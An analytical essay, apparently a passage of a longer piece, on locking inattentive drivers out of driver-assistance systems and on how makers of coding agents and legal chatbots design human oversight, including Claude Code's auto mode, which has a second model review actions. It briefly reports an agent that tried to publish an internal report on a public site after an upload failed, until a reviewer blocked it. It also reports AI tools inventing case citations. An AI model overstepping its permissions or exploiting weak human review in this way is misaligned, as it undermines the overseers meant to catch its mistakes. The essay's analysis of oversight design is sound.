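Some of the change was overdue. According to Not Tesla App's *Tesla Reduces FSD Beta 'Jail' Sentence*, owners reported waiting more than six months to regain access under the open-ended suspensions. The shorter forgiveness period is harder to defend. *Tesla Autopilot Strike*, an article on the fan site TeslaMagz, attributes it to drivers who were switching the system off to use a phone without risking a strike, which Tesla considered less safe than leaving it on. The article gives no figures, but the behaviour is plausible. If it is common, the threat of refusal does some harm even before Tesla refuses anyone. It would be better to keep the longer period and have the cabin camera warn about phone use in manual driving too, as the EU's rules on distraction warnings already require.

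### When refusal makes a driver safer

Suppose a driver is inattentive k times as often with the system on as when driving by hand, and the system prevents a share c of the crashes that inattention would otherwise cause. If all the danger comes from inattentive moments, the driver's risk with the system on, relative to driving by hand, is k(1 − c). Refusing the feature helps when this is more than 1. If the system prevents half of those crashes, the driver must be inattentive more than twice as often for refusal to help, and if it prevents 90 per cent, more than ten times as often.

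This separates two kinds of driver whom a monitor may treat alike. One watches the road reasonably well when he steers but reads messages when the car steers. His k may be large, so taking the feature away could make him much safer. The other is drunk or falling asleep, and would be in much the same state with his hands on the wheel. His k is close to 1, so he is better off in a car that keeps its lane. Refusing him the feature helps only if it persuades him not to drive.

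If a share q of refused drivers stay off the road, refusal helps when k(1 − c) is greater than 1 − q. With k = 1 and a system that prevents half the crashes (c = 0.5), refusal helps only if more than half of the refused drivers stay off the road.

Nobody has published a value of k for the drivers whom makers lock out. The 29 volunteers who drove a Volvo for four weeks were, as a group, distracted more often with the system on than when driving by hand, so k is probably above 1 for many people. But the researchers did not analyze the least vigilant drivers separately.

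The evidence on how locked-out drivers do when driving by hand is slightly better. The current version of Tesla's *Safety Score* predicts collisions per million miles driven without Full Self-Driving by multiplying a base rate by a factor for each kind of risky behaviour. The factor for a lockout is about 1.18. It was 1.32 in the previous version, according to Tesla's *Previous Safety Score Versions*. Tesla fitted the current formula to more than 26.5 billion miles of driving, so the link is probably real, though it is a correlation and the formula counts hard braking and speeding separately. Locked-out drivers thus seem somewhat worse than others at driving by hand, but not many times worse. This evidence does not include their crash rate with the system on, which Tesla could calculate.

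### Crash rates with and without partial automation

A driver who loses partial automation still has emergency braking and, in most new cars, lane-departure prevention, which steers only when the car drifts out of its lane. The useful comparison is therefore between partial automation and these features alone.

Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, made that comparison for IIHS. She counted police-reported crashes in 17 states involving Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. She included only crashes that partial automation ought to prevent, on the motorways where people mostly use it, and divided the count by estimated miles driven.

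BMWs with partial automation did not have significantly fewer lane-departure crashes than BMWs with lane-departure prevention alone. Rogues with partial automation did have lower crash rates, but their rates were also lower on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where the system would seldom have been on. The advantage probably came from something else about the cars or their buyers. For example, some Rogues had much better headlights than others, but Cicchino could not check whether that explained the difference.

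She left out rear-end crashes for the BMWs because those with adaptive cruise control also had more capable emergency braking. Earlier insurance research had found that property-damage claims fell by 25 per cent in BMWs with that combination, compared with 13 per cent in those with only emergency braking and collision warning. Adding lane centring brought no further reduction. A separate study of Super Cruise found no meaningful difference in crash risk between GM cars with and without it.

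This research is limited because it records which cars had the system but not when drivers used it. If drivers had the system on for 20 per cent of their motorway miles and it halved their risk during those miles, their total motorway risk would fall by only 10 per cent, which a study could easily miss. The cars are also old. The results rule out a large benefit from widespread use in those models, but they can't rule out a moderate benefit in a 2026 car.

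If the average driver is about as safe with the feature as without it, anyone whose attention falls much more than average when the car steers is probably safer without it. That supports refusing the feature to habitual phone users, but not to people who would be just as inattentive when steering themselves.

Tesla's own figures are far more favourable. The News Wheel's *No More $8,000 FSD* reports Tesla's claim that cars using Full Self-Driving have seven times fewer major and minor collisions than cars driven without it, and five times fewer collisions off the highway.

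Part of such a gap can come from where people use the system. In 2021, interstates carried 26 per cent of the miles Americans drove but had 10 per cent of the crashes, so other roads had about 3.2 times as many crashes per mile (calculated from figures in Cicchino's paper). A feature used only on interstates would look about three times as safe as driving elsewhere even if it did nothing. Goodall, whose work Cicchino cites, adjusted Tesla's earlier Autopilot figures for the share of freeway driving and found that the crash rates with and without Autopilot were closer than Tesla had reported.

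Road type can't explain all of a sevenfold gap, and the separate off-highway figure partly addresses that objection. But drivers also choose when to turn the system on, and they may take over when the road gets difficult, which would add the hardest miles to those driven without it. Suspension adds a smaller bias, because it moves some of the least attentive drivers' miles into the same group for a week at a time. Tesla has also acknowledged to NHTSA that limits in its data may have led it to under-report crashes, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

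The current Safety Score reflects the same optimism. It assigns a score of 100 to every mile driven with Full Self-Driving engaged, including the miles just before a lockout. A driver who scores 60 when driving manually and uses the system for 80 per cent of the distance sees a score of 92 in the app.

Newer reports give crash counts rather than rates. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, found 236 reported crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, added others from partly redacted federal records. A record month may mean worse driving or more Teslas with the system on, and nobody outside the company can tell which without mileage data.

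### The sleepy driver

Cutting the steering is dangerous when the driver is asleep, so most systems keep steering as they slow the car down. A Tesla now turns on its hazard lights and comes to a complete stop if the driver doesn't take over. The IIHS rated one system "good" at handling such emergencies, five "acceptable", five "marginal" and three "poor".

The drawback is that the car may stop in a traffic lane. Both Fords in the NTSB's investigation hit vehicles standing in a traffic lane at night. If a lane carries 300 vehicles an hour, 50 drivers will come upon a car that stands there for ten minutes, and every one of them has to notice it. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two fatal collisions in the United States involving Teslas that were standing in live lanes with driver assistance on. In the federal reports, Tesla redacted the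 reasons the cars had stopped, so the stops may have had nothing to do with an unresponsive driver. If they did, the safeguard endangered other people, and regulators ought to know.

Moving to the shoulder solves that problem, but the car has to cross traffic without a driver supervising it. It must detect vehicles coming up from behind and confirm that there is an empty shoulder. A car that can't do this reliably may be safer slowing down in its lane.

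Slowing without stopping also has advantages, at least for a minute or two. In 70 mph traffic, vehicles approach a car doing 35 mph at half the speed they would approach a stationary one, so a collision would have a quarter of the energy. Slowing without stopping also gives a sleeping driver more time to wake. The car can't continue this way for long, because it needs a supervising driver and doesn't have one. It could reasonably keep steering and slow down with its hazard lights on, then pull on to the shoulder if its sensors show a clear path, and stop in the lane only if they don't.

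If a driver falls asleep and then wakes up, a lockout leaves them to steer while tired for the rest of the trip, which may be an hour. Lane-departure prevention should stay on during that time, because it corrects a drifting car without giving the driver a reason to look away. The car could also direct the driver to the nearest place to rest.

### The drunk driver and the stalled rule

A drunk driver may respond to every alert. The Philadelphia driver looked back at the road within 3 seconds of the chime. If the car had detected that she was drunk and refused to steer, she would have driven through the same work zone by hand, probably no more safely. Refusing the feature at the start of the trip could do more good by deterring people who set out drunk because they expect the car to get them home, but nobody knows how many such people there are.

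For drunk drivers, then, refusing the whole trip, rather than just the feature, is what would clearly save lives. Congress asked for something close to this in the 2021 infrastructure law, which directed NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects impairment and prevents or limits driving, with a final rule due by November 2024. NHTSA consulted the public in January 2024 but went no further before the deadline. In March 2026 the NTSB listed the missed deadline among its findings on the two Ford crashes and wrote that the failure exposes the public to impaired drivers.

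Stopping drunk drivers is technically difficult partly because so few drivers are drunk. Suppose that 50 of every 10,000 trips have a driver over the limit, and that a sensor catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sober drivers. It would correctly stop 45 trips and wrongly stop about 100. A false alarm from an attention monitor is annoying, but a car that won't start can strand a sober person at night, so a sensor that blocks driving must be far more accurate. A carmaker could more easily justify withdrawing partial automation on weak evidence of drink, because a mistake would only mildly inconvenience the driver, but this achieves little if a drunk driver keeps driving manually. A speed cap falls between these two measures, because a sober driver who is wrongly flagged can still get home.

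### Objections to refusing

The first objection is that refusing the feature is paternalistic, since adults may legally take many risks with their own lives and a Tesla owner has paid for the feature. This has some force against requiring a seat belt, which mostly protects the wearer, although fastening one takes two seconds. It has little force against lockouts, because the people in other cars did not choose the risk. Drivers who are refused the feature also lose only a convenience and can still drive. A stronger objection is that refusing the feature protects nobody if the person then drives worse without it, which is a reason to aim refusals at drivers whose attention drops sharply only when the car steers.

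Fairness to drivers whom sensors misread is a more serious concern. In the month-long study of Tesla drivers, most of the lockouts with usable video of the driver's hands began with a hand already on the wheel. Those cars checked steering force, and Tesla's current rules allow only three strikeouts in cars that still do, compared with five in cars with a camera. A less reliable sensor produces more false strikeouts, so it should take more strikeouts to justify a week's suspension, though Tesla may reason that it should take fewer chances with drivers it knows less about.

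Another objection is that cameras misread people. According to one version of Tesla's manual, camera monitoring stops working when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes, but according to a 2026 US edition, it keeps working. The manual gives no error rates. Makers can answer much of this objection by testing cameras on a range of faces and eyewear, as Euro NCAP requires, and by letting drivers the camera can't read show attention with a hand on the wheel.

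Tesla also counts strikeouts by car, including those that "another driver" incurs, so a family can lose the feature because of one member. Tying the count to a driver's key or phone would fix most of this. InsideEVs' *Tesla Revokes Man's Full Self-Driving For 5 Days* describes another grievance, an owner whose $100 monthly subscription kept running through a five-day suspension. A credit for the lost days would have cost Tesla about $17 and would remove any suspicion that the company gains from suspending people.

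A suspension also requires a record, which some owners won't want their car to keep, but the record can be very small. Tesla needs the dates of at most five strikeouts to apply its present rule, and it can delete each date when that strikeout lapses. Video of the driver is more sensitive, because an insurer or a court might ask for it.

That answer makes an appeal harder. Owners can see on the touchscreen how many strikeouts they have left, but Tesla's manuals describe no way to contest one, and a driver who wants to prove that he was watching the road needs the footage. The car could store a few seconds from before each lockout, keep them inside the vehicle, and release them only if the driver appeals. A lockout that ends with the trip hardly needs an appeal process. A week's suspension would be over before most companies had answered the complaint, so an appeal could at best clear the driver's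 strikeout count. But a maker that removes the feature permanently should have to show the driver the evidence and let a person decide, rather than the software.

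## Designing the oversight of AI tools for their least careful users

Partial driving automation does most of a job and leaves a person to catch the mistakes. So do chatbots that draft legal briefs and coding agents, which are AI programs that write code and run commands on the user's computer. These tools are usually right, but their makers tell people to check what the tools do, and the makers rely on those checks to keep the products safe. Some people check carefully and others hardly check at all, so the makers of AI tools, like carmakers, have to decide whose behaviour to design for.

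### The same settings in another product

Like a car's designer, the designer of an AI tool chooses what counts as evidence that the user reviewed an action, when to prompt the user, and how much the tool may do unasked.

The usual evidence that someone reviewed an AI tool's action is a click. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) explains that the AI company's coding agent, Claude Code, asked by default for approval before every command and file change. Like a nudge of the steering wheel, a click on "approve" shows that someone is there, but not that they read anything. Courts sometimes ask for more. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a court rule that requires filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately, though a lawyer can sign the verification without checking either.

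A car alerts a driver who seems inattentive, but a coding agent asks for permission based on what it is about to do, whether the user is fresh or has just clicked through fifty prompts. Most of these prompts are about harmless commands, which makes them the equivalent of false alarms.

A cautious designer might let an agent read files without asking but require it to ask before deleting any. Most tools let users loosen these limits, either by always allowing a type of command or by turning off the permission prompts.

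### How often people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans are written for people to read, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most approval prompts in commercial tools show only a raw command on a single line. People also reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as preferring another approach, so the difference in rejection rates probably overstates the difference in care.

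In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

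The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people protecting their own files. Anthropic also sells the product that did better. But even the fresh testers missed five out of six dangerous commands, so people would need to be far more motivated than they were to review commands reliably.

Many users no longer answer permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 62 per cent of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of trouble with agents and users' files, and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information to judge the request. For instance, a prompt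 to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever the script contains.

Review by colleagues can weaken in the same way. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, its technology chief had set a one-year goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests (proposed code changes) that each engineer got merged. The company reached the target in the tenth month. The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

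| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The company seems to have had a fairly fixed supply of careful human attention, and the extra work went through without it. The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and neither did follow-up fixes, which suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. But He and colleagues point out that these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that becomes harder to maintain. The data also came from a single company with unlimited AI budgets.

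Lawyers' failures to check AI output are easier to count because judges write about them. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on AI-invented material, usually citations to nonexistent cases. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 by 12 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). US entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

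These counts cover only people who got caught. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were, so the rise could reflect wider use or more suspicious judges as well as less careful lawyers. People representing themselves are the largest group in the US entries, at 885 of 1,492.

### What five careless users can do

Suppose 100 people use a coding agent. Ninety-five of them review its actions and miss 5 per cent of the harmful ones. The other five approve everything and, because they don't stop to read, each get through five times as many actions. Harmful actions are equally common in everyone's work.

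The average user misses about 10 per cent of harmful actions. But the five careless users run 25 actions for every 95 that the others run, and they miss every harmful one. About 25 per cent of all harmful actions therefore get through, and the five users account for 84 per cent of those. A maker that looked only at its average user would underestimate the share that gets through by more than half.

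The table compares some remedies using the error rate from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where the automated reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 harmful actions that the agent had actually attempted at the company. The sample is small, and the rate is higher than the 11 per cent in the study with testers.

| Change | Harmful actions that pass |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
| The 95 careful users halve their misses | 23% |
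| The automated reviewer replaces everyone's own review | 17% |
| The automated reviewer replaces only the five careless users' review | 7.5% |

Better training for people who already check has almost no effect. Giving everyone the automated reviewer helps overall but makes the 95 careful users worse off, since their own misses rise from 5 to 17 per cent. Targeting the five least careful users works best by far, if the maker can identify them.

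All of this assumes that most people are careful, but the experiment gives reason to doubt that. If ordinary users miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands, as the testers did, nearly everyone is like the five, and the automated reviewer is a large improvement for almost everybody. The Claude Code figures on skipped prompts also suggest that carelessness is widespread, though not all of these users are necessarily careless. Someone may turn the prompts off for a throwaway project and read everything on an important one.

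### What European law requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires makers of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight must reduce risks both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. American regulators have also applied the foreseeable-misuse standard to Autopilot. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces.

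Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because people can know about a risk and still be careless. The testers who approved dangerous commands might well have agreed that people click through prompts too quickly, just as most hands-free drivers agree that they should watch the road. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers and not adequately addressing design and context as causes of the bias. The Act does let makers build oversight measures into the product, but it sets no equivalent of Euro NCAP's limit of 10 seconds looking away in any 30, and a maker could argue that a warning is enough.

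The rule also does not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the start date for most stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit decisions and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Paul Weiss. An ordinary coding agent or a lawyer's chatbot would usually fall outside both groups.

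### Relying on the user's responsibility

Courts hold lawyers responsible for the briefs they sign, whatever software wrote them, much as car makers would like everyone to hold drivers responsible. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which 14 of the 60 cases that a defence lawyer cited in one brief did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his explanation contained another false citation. He then filed a proposed reply with one more. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself.

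The judge found bad faith and entered judgment against his client by default. The punishment was severe, but it came after the damage, and part of it fell on the client. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford observes that invented citations persist despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. The database can't show whether they would be even more common without those measures, but it does show that hundreds of lawyers a year still don't check their citations, despite a clear professional duty backed by fines and suspension.

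The argument is even weaker for people without lawyers. Someone who cannot afford a lawyer and asks a chatbot for help has no legal training and may not know that it can invent cases. Even tools sold to lawyers need checking. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which legal research tools that look up documents before answering gave false or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

### Setting defaults for the careless

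Anthropic has moved towards designing for users who do not read permission prompts. It released auto mode as a preview in March 2026 and made it the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans from 14 August. Reading files and editing code inside the user's project need no review. Other actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services, go to a second model for review. This model sees the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the tool goes back to asking the user for approval.

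The second model works in two stages, and its designers had to trade missed harms against false alarms, as the designers of a driver monitor do. A quick filter alone missed 6.6 per cent of the real harmful actions and blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless ones. Adding a slower check of whatever the filter flagged cut the needless blocks to 0.4 per cent but raised the misses to 17 per cent. Someone who runs 500 harmless commands in a day would have 2 of them blocked instead of about 42.

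Anthropic compared sessions from real use that its safety system had already flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 per cent of sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and users had chosen their own mode, so people doing riskier work may have been more likely to approve actions by hand. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to favour fewer interruptions, since it says business customers who adopted auto mode produce about 25 per cent more pull requests.

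A stricter attention reminder in a car bothers careful drivers too, but an AI tool's default for careless users does not have to bother everyone else. With coding agents, fewer prompts can be both less annoying and safer, because each prompt uses up some of the reviewer's attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a safeguard that refers five hundred actions a day to a person can have a worse outcome than one that refers five.

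Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who really do read every command, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. The default also doesn't bind the least careful users, because anyone who has already chosen another setting can keep it, and the mode that skips all checks is still available.

### Widening and narrowing a tool's freedom by the user's record

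An adaptive tool would let careful users approve actions themselves and send careless users' actions to an automated reviewer. A user's approval history is a poor guide to how careful they are. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than growing trust. A tool that asked less often after a long run of approvals would reward the five users in the illustration, much as Tesla's streak counter may reward a driver who isn't watching.

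Turning off approval prompts is also an unreliable sign of carelessness. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users both approve actions automatically and interrupt the agent more often than others do. They may have moved their attention from single commands to the work as a whole.

A better test would borrow the method of Anthropic's experiment. The tool could occasionally show a dangerous-looking prompt that does nothing when approved, and record whether the user refuses. Two such tests would separate the users in the illustration almost perfectly, because all five careless users would fail both, while a careful user would fail both only once in 400 times. If real users are more like the testers, though, about three-quarters of them would fail both, and the maker would learn only that it needs a stricter default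 for everyone. Users might also resent the trick, or learn to spot the planted prompts without reading the others more carefully.

Adapting to the user's present state may be easier for an AI tool than for a car, because the tool can count the prompts someone has answered that day, while a car has to monitor the driver's eyelids. The testers were catching only 5 per cent of dangerous commands after 50 prompts, so a tool could send everything after the first few dozen prompts to an automated reviewer and then ask the user only about irreversible actions. It could also adjust its oversight to the type of work. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* uses auto mode for all his own coding but goes back to approving each step when the work touches other teams.

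Banning a user with a bad record from an AI tool is harder to enforce than locking a driver out of a car's driver-assistance system, because the user can switch to a rival product. Courts have had trouble enforcing even their own restrictions. Greenberg Traurig's *Three Strikes And You're Out* (2026) describes a plaintiff whom a federal judge had restricted from filing further motions. The plaintiff filed a flurry of them anyway, and nearly all showed signs of AI fabrication.

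### Where the parallel fails

Unlike a collision, many of a coding agent's mistakes can be undone. Auto mode lets the agent edit files inside a project without review partly because version control, software that keeps earlier copies of the code, lets the user inspect the changes afterwards. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether an action is reversible. Designers can save users' attention by letting the agent make mistakes that are easy to undo and stopping it only before those that are not, an option they don't have with a car. For example, Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt, but if it hadn't, deleting the page later might not have helped.

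AI agents also give people more time to respond than cars do. A driver may have two seconds, while an agent can wait overnight. Stopping an agent is usually safe, whereas a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause a crash. A maker can therefore block any action that is in doubt. But people don't necessarily use the time they have. At the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer to get from first human review to merging. The company dealt with the queue largely by letting changes bypass human reviewers.

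Attention to a text is much harder to observe than attention to a road. A camera can show roughly whether a driver is looking through the windshield, but a person can stare at a page of code without following it. A tool could measure how long the page stayed open or require a written comment, but users would learn to satisfy those checks, just as Tesla drivers learned when to nudge the wheel.

Software can sometimes check the output directly, so that less depends on the user. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the legal website LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and found that 53 per cent were citations to cases that do not exist, 20 per cent were false quotations and 26 per cent were misdescriptions of real cases. A reliable database lookup should catch nearly all of the invented cases, and comparing quotations with the published opinions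 should catch most of the false ones. Catching the misdescriptions still takes a reader who understands the case.

Finally, an organisation can add a second reviewer, while a car has only one driver. Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. In the illustration, if a randomly chosen user checked every action another user had approved, and their mistakes were independent, the share of harmful actions that pass would fall from 25 per cent to about 2.4 per cent. Real reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because someone who knows a colleague has approved a change has a reason to skim it. In the study by He and colleagues, about half of the pull requests got an approval with no comment.

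Most of the people in Charlotin's database work alone, so the first other person to check their work is often the other side's lawyer or the judge. In the New York trademark case, the court ordered the lawyer who cited the invented cases to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who reported them.
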